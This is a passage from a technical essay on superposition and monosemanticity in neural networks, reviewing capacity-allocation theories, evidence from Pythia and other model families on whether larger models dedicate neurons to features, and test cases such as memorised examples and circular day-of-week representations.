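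They solved one case exactly. The network has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and its output is the squared length of Wx plus a bias. The answer depends on the kurtosis k of the features, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, which is large when the feature is usually zero. For k above 3,

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(k − 3),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. For k = 21, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance exceeds λ and nothing if it is below λ/10. A feature of importance λ/2 gets 0.44 of a dimension.

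The marginal value of capacity, λ, also explains why a feature should eventually stop sharing a dimension. Suppose there are infinitely many features and their importance approaches zero. At any fixed positive λ, only finitely many features are important enough to receive capacity, so together they use a finite amount. Once the network has more dimensions than that, λ has to fall. As the number of dimensions D grows, λ therefore approaches zero and eventually drops below the importance of any given feature. From then on, that feature has a full dimension.

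In a simpler case, a model has N features and D dimensions, and all but one of the features have importance 1. Scherlis and colleagues show that the remaining feature gets a full dimension once its importance reaches (N − 1)/(D − 1), however sparse the features are. With 100 features, it has to be 11 times as important as the others if there are 10 dimensions, but only about twice as important if there are 50.

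This theory, too, covers only dimensions. The squared length of Wx stays the same when all the directions rotate together, so the solved case cannot show whether a feature's dimension lines up with a neuron. Scherlis and colleagues also assume that each division of capacity within the limits can be achieved by some choice of directions. They prove this for the optimum of their own model.

### How many features get a neuron

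Dravid and colleagues apply the same idea to single neurons. They give the feature ranked r in importance an isolation score s_r, which is the variance ratio introduced earlier with some unavoidable noise added to the variance from other features.

One derivation of the value of isolating a feature treats the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. If the feature has variance 1 and both it and the noise are Gaussian, the feature's variance after seeing the neuron's activation is 1/(1 + s_r), where s_r is the neuron's signal-to-noise ratio. The expected gain in predicting the feature is ½ log(1 + s_r). Raising s_r from 0 to 1 gains as much as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7, because each step doubles 1 + s_r.

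The budget comes from the total variance of the activations, which Dravid and colleagues assume grows no faster than the number of neurons N. Since every neuron contains at least a fixed amount of noise, the isolation scores cannot add up to more than κN, for some constant κ. The best allocation is then the one that solves

maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN and s_r ≥ 0,

where the importance w_r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1.

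The solution again equalises marginal values. A little more isolation for feature r is worth w_r/(1 + s_r), and this must equal the same price λ for every feature that receives any isolation. With β = 2, feature 10 is a hundredth as important as feature 1, so it receives nothing until feature 1 has reached a score of 99. Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation runs out. There s is 0, so λ equals the importance of a feature of rank r₀, and for all ranks up to r₀

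s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1.

To find r₀, Dravid and colleagues replace the sum in the budget by an integral from 1 to r₀:

κN = (r₀^β − βr₀)/(β − 1) + 1.

For large networks, the term r₀^β dominates, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). A feature has its own neuron if s_r is at least τ, which holds for ranks up to r₀(1 + τ)^(−1/β).

For β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3, the budget equation is N = (r₀ − 1)², and each feature up to rank r₀/2 has its own neuron.

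| Neurons | r₀ | Features with their own neuron | Share of neurons | Isolation of feature 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 50 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 159,201 | 400 | 200 | 0.13% | 0 |
| 638,401 | 800 | 400 | 0.06% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 500 | 0.05% | 5.3 |

Feature 400 is not isolated at all until the network has about 159,000 neurons. It crosses the threshold at about 638,000 neurons, and in a network of a million it accounts for 84 percent of its neuron's variance. In larger networks its score only rises, as the threshold reading requires.

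The integral makes the counts somewhat too high. The original sum gives 39 features instead of 50 and 390 instead of 500, but the count still grows tenfold.

The sum also shows why the share shrinks. In the network of 10,000 neurons, feature 1 takes about 6,200 of the 10,000 units of isolation. For that score, its neuron would need more than 6,000 times the average variance of a neuron in the layer. Dravid and colleagues prove that a network cannot exceed the budget, but not that it can concentrate so much of it on one feature. If a single feature's score cannot exceed 99, or 99 percent of a neuron's variance, the budget equation becomes roughly N = 18r₀, and about 2.8 percent of neurons have a feature to themselves at every network size.

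The capacity account has such a limit because no feature can use more than one dimension. With k = 21 and the same importance curve, its formula gives about two thirds of the dimensions to features that don't share, however large the network is. Both theories therefore imply that any given feature eventually stops sharing, but they disagree about how much of a large network consists of such features. Dravid and colleagues devised their model to explain a shrinking fraction they had already measured in real networks, so its agreement with that measurement is weak evidence for its details.

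### When importance does not fall

Now suppose all features are equally important and always outnumber neurons four to one. Because returns diminish, the best allocation splits the budget equally. With κ = 1, each feature gets N/(4N) = 0.25 in a network of any size. No feature ever reaches a score of 3, or even 1, so the large-model definition would imply that there are no features.

The capacity account leads to the same result, giving N equally important features in D dimensions D/N of a dimension each. Elhage and colleagues also observed this in their toy model. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network represents, and each is as crowded as before. If the features are dense, returns increase, and D of the N features get a full dimension. But nothing determines which D, so they can differ between training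 runs, and no feature reliably gets its own dimension.

A flat curve doesn't keep features from getting their own neurons if the pool of features is finite and fixed as the network grows. With 10,000 equally important features, each has a score of N/10,000, so they all reach 3 at 30,000 neurons. The exception arises only if new features of the same importance keep appearing as fast as the network gains neurons.

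The argument can also fail when the importance curve is not completely flat, although Elhage and colleagues name flatness as the only exception. If one feature is twice as important as each of the others, and the network keeps four features per neuron as it grows, that feature's score is about 1.5 in every large network. It therefore never gets a neuron, even though it is the most important feature. The argument works only if importance falls toward zero, so that only finitely many features are nearly as important as the one in question.

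How fast importance falls with rank doesn't affect whether a given feature crosses the threshold, but it greatly affects when. Dravid and colleagues assume β greater than 1, which keeps the total importance of all features finite. With β = 0.5 and four features per neuron, every feature still crosses eventually. Feature 400 crosses at only 6,241 neurons, because the most important features use less of the budget, and the share of neurons dedicated to a single feature settles near 6 percent. When importance falls very slowly, crossing takes much longer. At β = 0.1, r₀ has to be about a million times a feature's rank before that feature has a score of 3.

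Nobody has measured this curve for a real network. Elhage and colleagues list measuring it as an open question and suggest that one might infer the curve by training models of different sizes and comparing their losses.

### What the derivation takes for granted

All of these models start from a given list of features. In the toy model the list is the input, and in the allocation model it is the ranking from 1 onward. These models can show that a network would give neurons to the features on the list, but not that "cat" and "car" belong on it instead of "cat + car" and "cat − car". The ranking also stays the same as the network grows, which rules out by assumption the earlier case in which larger models replace a neuron for dogs with neurons for breeds.

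The calculations also assume that features are uncorrelated. When Elhage and colleagues made two features a and b always appear together and left room for only one, the network represented their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and ignored the difference between them. If fur and ears nearly always occur together, a small network may therefore reliably have one dimension for the combination, while a larger network may have one for each. The combination would then count as a feature under a definition that requires a dedicated neuron only at some network size.

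A larger network can also reduce interference without giving any feature its own neuron. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which Dravid and colleagues cite for their assumption that networks remain in superposition as they grow, distinguishes weak from strong superposition. In the weak regime, the loss comes mainly from features the network does not represent. In the strong regime, the loss falls roughly as a power of the width, regardless of how often each feature occurs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the geometry behind a toy model of the strong regime. If directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlap between two features averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves it for all pairs and makes every feature easier to read.

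Measurements on the output layer of language models are compatible with this picture, but according to the survey, they do not show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. The output layer reads from the residual stream, which has no neurons, so features could still be isolated in the MLP layers. However, the result undermines the assumption that a network must dedicate neurons to features to make good use of extra width.

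Finally, training by gradient descent may not reach the optimal allocation. Even in the toy model with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the best, because training often got stuck in a worse arrangement. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived their model from training dynamics. When they simulated it with up to 131,072 neurons and six values of β, the number of neurons that matched across two simulated networks grew as N^(1/β), as predicted. But they had built the optimal isolation scores into the simulated activations, so the simulation confirms that their matching procedure can detect isolated features without testing whether training isolates them.

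## Whether models with more room give features their own neurons

The allocation theories predict that a wide enough network has a neuron for any given feature, provided that importance falls toward zero. A direct test would train several networks at each of many sizes and look for the size beyond which every network has a neuron for a given property. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, but with only one model of each size.

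### One property at seven sizes

Gurnee and colleagues collected labelled text for more than 100 properties, such as the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word, or the occupation of a person. They looked for these properties in seven Pythia models, which are language models of different sizes trained on the same data. The smallest has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000.

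They trained sparse probes for each model, layer and property. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the property is present, and a sparse probe uses only k of the layer's neurons. They lowered k from 256 to 1. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with many, that neuron may be dedicated to the property.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that have the property) with recall (the share of inputs with the property that are flagged). Suppose a neuron is active on 100 passages, 80 of them French, and the data contain 160 French passages. Its precision as a detector of French is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

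On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but the pattern varied by property. Facts about people, and some properties that describe a whole passage, had single neurons only in models above a certain size. Results for parts of speech and compound words were similar at every size. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one general neuron with several specific ones. For example, instead of a neuron for words in capitals, it may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. They offer this example as an illustration and did not measure it.

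The compound words show that a neuron can be a good probe for a feature without being dedicated to it. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that distinguished the compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its two words. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model can still identify the compound by combining neurons. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words the researchers observed.

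Compound words are unusually well suited to sharing neurons. The current word and the one before it form only one pair, so two compounds never occur at the same position. Sharing therefore causes little interference, and giving a compound its own neuron would bring little benefit. If other features are also mutually exclusive, they may keep sharing neurons in very large models, even if they are important.

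The best candidates for dedicated neurons were in the middle layers and responded to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or code in the language Go. Gurnee and colleagues fixed a neuron at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in the model with 6.9 billion. The French neuron in the larger model may be just as dedicated, because a neuron is dedicated to French if French explains its activations, even when many other neurons also carry information about French.

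Showing that a neuron responds to nothing else is much harder. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on such titles. Most of the rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score. Another neuron seemed at first to respond to hockey players but turned out to respond to Canada. A neuron's second feature is even harder to find when it is rare, because a random sample of text may not contain it.

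A failed probe is ambiguous too. If athletes can be identified from a group of neurons but not from any single one, the feature may be in superposition, or the model may have a dedicated neuron for each sport and none for athletes in general. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one can distinguish these cases by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. But this check doesn't work for a combination like "living female soccer player", where separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer would all be active at once.

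### Neurons that recur across model families

Gurnee and colleagues could find neurons only for properties they had thought to label. Dravid and colleagues needed no labels, because they paired neurons that were each other's closest match across two models. Their method also bears more directly on the word "reliably", because they applied it to models from different families, with different architectures and training data.

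For language, they paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and compared their neurons on about 10 million tokens of text. The models had from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For vision, they paired image generators with image-recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images. In both domains the number of matched neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7.

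The smallest language models in the comparison have about 40,000 neurons and the largest about 2 million, 50 times as many. With α = 0.6, the number of matches grows about tenfold over this range, while their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its initial value.

Two controls make it unlikely that the procedure itself produces this growth. Untrained networks yielded hardly any matches and showed no trend with size. Dravid and colleagues also shuffled one model's inputs, so they correlated its activations on one piece of text with the other model's activations on a different piece. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend. When they counted only neurons that recurred in three families, or accepted looser matches, the count still grew more slowly than the total number of neurons.

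This is good evidence that larger models have more neurons that recur in other models of similar size. But Dravid and colleagues counted the matches at each size without tracking individual properties from one size to the next. The count could rise even if some properties lost their neurons, as long as more properties gained them. Such losses would contradict the threshold reading of the definition.

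They did examine which kinds of text activated the matched neurons most. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics made up more of these texts, relative to their share of the data, and general prose and conversation made up less. More exposure to code cannot explain the shift, because all Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text. Unmatched neurons showed no such shift. We would expect this pattern if less important features get their own neurons only in larger models, but the five categories of text are too broad to identify individual features.

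### Whether the recurring neurons respond to one thing

A recurring neuron may still respond to several features, so Dravid and colleagues also measured selectivity. In language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, which indicates which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. They calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are far from the rest. In Pythia, the average rose with model size for matched neurons, while for unmatched neurons it stayed near zero and declined.

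This measure depends on how a neuron affects the output, whereas monosemanticity depends on what activates it. A neuron that responds to two unrelated phrases but promotes the same few tokens after both would score high. A neuron that responds only to French might promote thousands of tokens and score low.

For vision models, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether each neuron was monosemantic from the 20 images that activated it most. The share it judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. To check how well GPT-5.4 understood the neurons, they gave it ten new images for each of a sample of neurons and asked which would activate the neuron. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The share it judged monosemantic fell when it saw more images per neuron, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about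 the same, so the gap is better evidence than the percentages.

Dravid and colleagues treat both measures as proxies that show trends in whole populations of neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another problem with measuring polysemanticity in language models. Inputs that express different concepts may share a word form. A neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about both rivers and finance could look polysemantic, although it may only track the word.

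The most detailed test uses one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues selected the functions that activated it most from a collection in several programming languages, stopping at 16 million tokens, the size of the collection's JavaScript portion. They made a second selection in the same way, using an unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript. Then they continued training a GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower perplexity means better predictions.

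| How the code was selected | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| By the true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron responded to nearly all the JavaScript, and the code it selected was almost as useful for training as the correctly labelled code. The unmatched neuron also responded to PHP and to other code that resembles JavaScript. This is strong evidence that the matched neuron distinguishes JavaScript from other programming languages. Since the collection contained only code, the test couldn't show whether the neuron also responds to anything in ordinary prose. Dravid and colleagues present the test as a case study, so it doesn't establish how many matched neurons are this selective.

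### Why average selectivity can fall

Other measurements seem to contradict these. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, found that monosemanticity falls as language models grow. They took 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored every activation z by

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²,

where z̄ is the neuron's average activation and S² is its variance. The score is large when an activation is far from the neuron's average. They calculated it for three sets of labelled text, divided by natural language, by programming language and by the source of the document. For each neuron, they took the label with the highest average score and compared the scores for that label with the scores for all inputs.

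They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic was smaller in larger models for all three sets of labels. The average scores for the best label also fell.

A random sample of neurons can give this result even if the number of dedicated neurons is rising. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons has 4,000 dedicated ones, and this number grows as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.6. A model with 2 million neurons would then have about 42,000 dedicated neurons, but they would make up only 2 percent of the total. A sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about 100 dedicated neurons in the small model and about 21 in the large one. If the remaining neurons also become less selective, as Dravid and colleagues found for unmatched neurons, average selectivity falls even faster.

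The labels may exaggerate the decline. Suppose 10 percent of inputs are JavaScript. A neuron that is on for all of them and off for everything else has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.9. A neuron that is on only for a construct found in 1 percent of the JavaScript inputs and nowhere else is just as monosemantic, but its statistic is 0.009. Its average score for JavaScript would be about 10, slightly above the first neuron's 9, so this effect alone cannot explain why the average scores also fell. But a neuron for question marks would have an average score of about 1 for every language that uses them equally often, the same as a neuron that responds to nothing in particular. Wang and colleagues therefore show that random neurons in larger models distinguish these broad categories less well, which is weaker than showing that those neurons respond to more features.

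*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large experiment with human participants on nine vision models. Models that were larger or trained on larger datasets were no easier to interpret, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. The nine models also differ in architecture and training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. Like the Pythia measurements, it measures how interpretable a model's units are in general, so the number of clear neurons could still grow with model size while the number of unclear ones grows faster.

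The number of dedicated neurons matters more to the large-model definition than their share of the network. The definition does not require whole networks to be understandable one neuron at a time, so the evidence from averages counts less against it than against the hope that scale will make them so.

### Features that share a neuron by accident

In the allocation theories, features share neurons because there is too little room. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, describes a different cause that operates even when neurons outnumber features.

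The network in that report resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with n features and m hidden neurons, but m is at least as large as n, and training penalises the absolute size of the hidden activations. Each training input contains exactly one feature.

Every feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. The pressure to represent the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Suppose that in one step the pressure adds half of a weight's size and the penalty subtracts 0.1. (Real steps are much smaller.) A weight of 0.3 then grows to 0.35, while a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05. Weights above 0.2 grow and weights below it shrink. This threshold rises as the feature becomes better represented, until only one neuron still represents the feature.

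Two features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the features form an antipodal pair, and the output ReLU removes the interference, so training does not separate them. Any two features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half of the time. Since there are about n²/2 pairs, about n²/(4m) neurons end up with two features.

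With 256 features, this formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed well with the formula. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, 64 times the number of features. Lecomte et al. found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental sharing.

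If the number of features is fixed, accidental sharing only means that the network must be larger before a feature reliably has its own neuron. With n features and m neurons, the fraction of features that share is about n/(2m), which is one half when there are as many neurons as features and about 3 percent when there are 16 times as many. But if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the fraction doesn't fall. A given feature would have its own neuron in some training runs and share one in others, however large the network became. All features in this model are equally important, so it doesn't show whether a more important feature would be less likely to share a neuron by accident.

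The result depends on two simplifications. First, the hidden neurons can take negative values. A ReLU neuron cannot, so two features could not share it this way. Second, the features never occur together, so the model avoids the errors that antipodal pairs cause when both members are present. In the discussion below the report, one of its authors defends the second assumption by arguing that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agrees that someone should vary how often they do and measure the effect.

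Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a list of the things a neuron responds to does not reveal why the neuron is polysemantic. To show that a layer lacks room, a researcher would have to recover more features from it than it has dimensions.

### Equal loss, different neurons

Networks with the same size, data and loss can differ greatly in how many features have their own neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks to recover 512 features from an input that compressed them into 64 numbers. On average, eight features were present at a time. Most of the networks had one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, or two per feature.

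Jermyn and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. All the networks reached the same loss. Networks trained at low learning rates had many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. The researchers used a strict definition of a monosemantic neuron: more than 99.9 percent of its summed responses to the 512 features, presented one at a time, had to come from a single feature. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

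The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. With a bias of −0.3, a neuron whose own feature adds 1 has an activation of 0.7, while interference of 0.2 from other features alone leaves it at zero. So Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases of about −1, which initially kept every neuron inactive, and let the biases shrink toward zero until the neurons became active. With this change, networks became highly monosemantic even at low learning rates.

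The number of monosemantic neurons also rose with the width of the layer, although their share peaked when there was one neuron per feature. Networks that started with negative biases had a slightly higher loss than the others in layers of 256 to 512 neurons, but a slightly lower loss in wider layers. This agrees with the argument from limited room, since mixing features was useful only while neurons were scarce.

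Yet even with extra room, some training procedures did not reach the monosemantic solution. Among the networks with equal loss, the loss did not favor that solution. In a second task, which required computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but some networks still ended up largely polysemantic, even when they started with negative biases. Training often failed to find the best arrangement in this task, contrary to what the allocation theories assume.

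How long the networks were trained also mattered. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had almost stopped improving. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which contribute little to the loss. A large model could therefore lack a neuron for a rare property because its training ended too early.

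They also found a limit that doesn't depend on the number of neurons. As features became more common, the networks became more polysemantic, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 features were present at a time. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, more common features made the networks less polysemantic. The results differ because the input here compresses the features into 64 numbers before they reach the neurons, and if too many features are present at once, no layer can recover them exactly. A wider layer cannot give a feature a monosemantic neuron if its input doesn't contain enough information to identify the feature. In transformers, the residual stream may therefore have to grow along with the MLP layers.

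### Training for cleaner neurons

Researchers have changed real language models in several ways to get the same result. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layers with SoLU, which multiplies each coordinate by its softmax, a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the coordinate exceeds the others by more. With four neurons, the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). So a feature spread evenly over the four neurons loses three quarters of its strength, while a feature with its own neuron loses about 5%.

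In blinded comparisons, people found a larger share of neurons interpretable in the SoLU models, with little or no loss in performance. But the models also needed a normalisation step after SoLU, and this step can scale small activations back up. The researchers warned that SoLU may make some features clearer by hiding others in these small activations. A higher share of interpretable neurons therefore doesn't prove that more of the model's features have their own neurons. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU in their toy models, but the networks behaved so differently that the team stopped without clear results.

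Another approach restricts the connections between neurons. Jermyn and colleagues hoped to reduce the computation wide layers need by removing connections at random before training, but removing even a modest number raised the loss considerably. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI instead forced most weights to be zero and let training determine which connections to keep. For several simple tasks, they could isolate small circuits whose neurons often corresponded to natural concepts. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capabilities, but larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. The researchers had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These results suggest that size helps when training also favours sparse connections, at least in small models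 and on narrow tasks.

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats such methods as a separate field called interpretability by design, which includes training for sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention.

Wang and colleagues instead try to reduce the number of monosemantic neurons, because they think losing them helps large models perform well. During training, they added a penalty that suppresses activations far from a neuron's average. They report that the method is effective in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The penalty doesn't measure how many features a neuron responds to, so it may also suppress other unusual activations. Still, if models can perform well under such a penalty, good performance may not require important features to have their own neurons.

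Training can also affect neurons unintentionally. Dravid and colleagues found one family of vision models, DINOv3, in which the number of matched neurons did not rise steadily with model size. Its predecessor, DINOv2, followed the usual trend. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps certain statistics of its intermediate representations close to what they were earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons represent features, but they did not test this by training the models without the constraint.

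### Which training the definition should allow

"Sufficiently large" therefore has to mean "sufficiently large and trained in a certain way". In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, size and good performance together did not determine which features got neurons. But ordinary training is enough for some features. Pythia and OPT models have matching JavaScript neurons, although nobody trained either family to have clean neurons, and many other neurons recur across families in the same way.

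For other properties, the definition needs a limit on which training methods are allowed. Without one, a researcher could reward a network for making one neuron track the sum cat + car. Every large enough network trained this way would have such a neuron, so the sum would count as a feature. A reasonable rule would allow training to favour sparse activations or simple connections in general, but not to reward a neuron for tracking a particular property. Negative initial biases, SoLU and sparse weights all satisfy this rule.

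Even so, a general preference can affect which properties get neurons, as the preference for small activations does in Zhou and Klindt's theorem. Anyone who calls a property a feature in the large-model sense should therefore specify the architecture, data and training procedure the claim is meant to cover.

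## Properties that test the definition

Even when the architecture, data and training procedure are fixed, the large-model definition gives odd or unclear results for some properties. More careful wording can fix some of these cases, but others raise doubts about whether a larger network is the right place to look for a smaller one's features.

### A dog neuron that larger models replace

If medium-sized vision models have a dog neuron but larger ones replace it with, say, a hundred neurons for breeds, then "dog" is a feature only on the some-size reading of "sufficiently large", which doesn't require every larger model to keep the neuron.

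Each medium-sized model has a neuron that responds only to dogs, but under the threshold reading, a researcher who reported a dog feature there would be wrong, because larger models have no such neuron. If the splitting never stops, so that "beagle" gives way to "beagle puppy" and then to "beagle puppy on grass", no property in the series keeps its neuron at every size above some minimum, and none of them is a feature. The some-size reading avoids these problems, but it counts as a feature any combination that a small network represents with one neuron, such as fur and ears.

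A defender can reply that a large network still has a use for the general neuron. The neuron adds little for pedigree dogs, because the next layer can detect "dog" by summing the hundred breed neurons. But mongrels fit no breed, so a neuron for dogs in general may help the network recognise them.

The sum of the breed neurons is still a direction in the larger network, but that is not enough to make "dog" a feature when it has no neuron of its own. The sum of the cat neuron and the car neuron is also a direction, and the definition was supposed to exclude cat + car.

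The simplest way to fix the definition is to call "dog" a feature at a certain model size. That fits what researchers observe, but they could no longer hope to use one very large model to determine which properties a smaller model has in superposition.

### One memorised example

A network can also lower its training loss by memorising particular examples. If the allocation argument is right, a wide enough network should give a neuron to anything that lowers the loss. That might include the property "is training image 4,187", which few researchers would want to list as a feature alongside curves and dog heads.

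Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on limited data. The data had 10,000 features, each present in one example in a thousand, and the hidden layer had two dimensions. With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. Henighan and colleagues say that in the first case the network learned "single data point features" instead of generalising ones.

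In comments published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reports that such networks switch to generalising features once each feature has occurred about ten times in the data. He also found that an example that occurred five times in a set of 30,000 took the place of one of the five features. He explains this with a rough comparison. A typical example contains ten features, so memorising this one gets 5 × 10 = 50 feature values right. A single feature is present in about 30 of the 30,000 examples, so learning it gets only about 30 right.

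These hidden layers have no neurons in the strict sense, and the networks stored the memorised examples in superposition. The experiments therefore don't show that a large network would dedicate a neuron to one example. Henighan and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would, pointing out that a neuron for each memorised text would be extremely inefficient and that memorised texts are ideal candidates for superposition because no two occur at once. Like compound words, they can share neurons with almost no interference.

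If such neurons appeared, a defender of the definition could appeal to the word "reliably". Networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data should learn the same generalising features but memorise different examples. Requiring a feature to have its own neuron in all of these networks would therefore exclude most memorised examples. It would still admit texts that nearly every sample contains many times, such as a common software licence, but this seems right, since a language model encounters them as often as many ordinary concepts.

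Excluding the others, however, may leave out part of what a network does. Olah looked for memorised examples in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each training image, he calculated the largest share of the squared activations that the image accounts for along any single direction. A few images, mostly strange-looking ones, scored almost 100 times higher than typical images. Olah considers this far from conclusive, but if the network does treat these images as special cases, an account that omits them is incomplete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he speculates that extremely rare features, possibly including memorised items, may be the vast majority of a network's features. The strict reading of "reliably" would exclude many of them.

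### Days on a circle

A neuron's activation is a single number, which suits properties that vary in degree, but the day of the week does not. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They looked for groups whose activations they could split neither into independent parts nor into parts that never occur together. In both models they found the days of the week and the months of the year, arranged in order around circles.

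Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, and a ReLU neuron that tracked only that coordinate would be active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. With both coordinates, "two days later" is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Sunday to Tuesday without a special rule for the end of the week.

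Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 possible weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the 144 equivalent questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. For each model, the researchers trained a probe to find a circle in the activations at the name of the day. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activations to their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing all the activations at that position.

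The probe might have found a circle only because the researchers trained it to find one, so they repeated the experiment in layer 8 of Mistral using the plane the sparse autoencoder had already identified. They measured the old answer's score minus the new answer's, which is negative when the new answer scores higher. The difference averaged −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the ordinary probe. They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and the answers suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

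So there is good evidence that these models compute with a two-dimensional quantity in this task. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so a model can have a circle without using it for such sums. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

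The circles are in the residual stream, which has no neurons, so the definition depends on what the MLP layers of a larger model would do. They might have one neuron for each day. The definition would then count the seven days as features but not the circle, although the smaller model computes with it. Or a few neurons might represent coordinates in the plane of the circle. But any pair of perpendicular axes describes the circle equally well, so different networks could use different axes, and then no neuron would recur reliably across them.

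Olah replied to an earlier version of the paper in the same Anthropic updates. He concedes that *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale linearly. He thinks that only the second claim is essential, and that features with several dimensions can satisfy it. Each point on the circle defines a ray from zero, and moving outward along the ray changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. A ray behaves much like a one-dimensional feature, but there are infinitely many rays and none is special. In a footnote to the later version, Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

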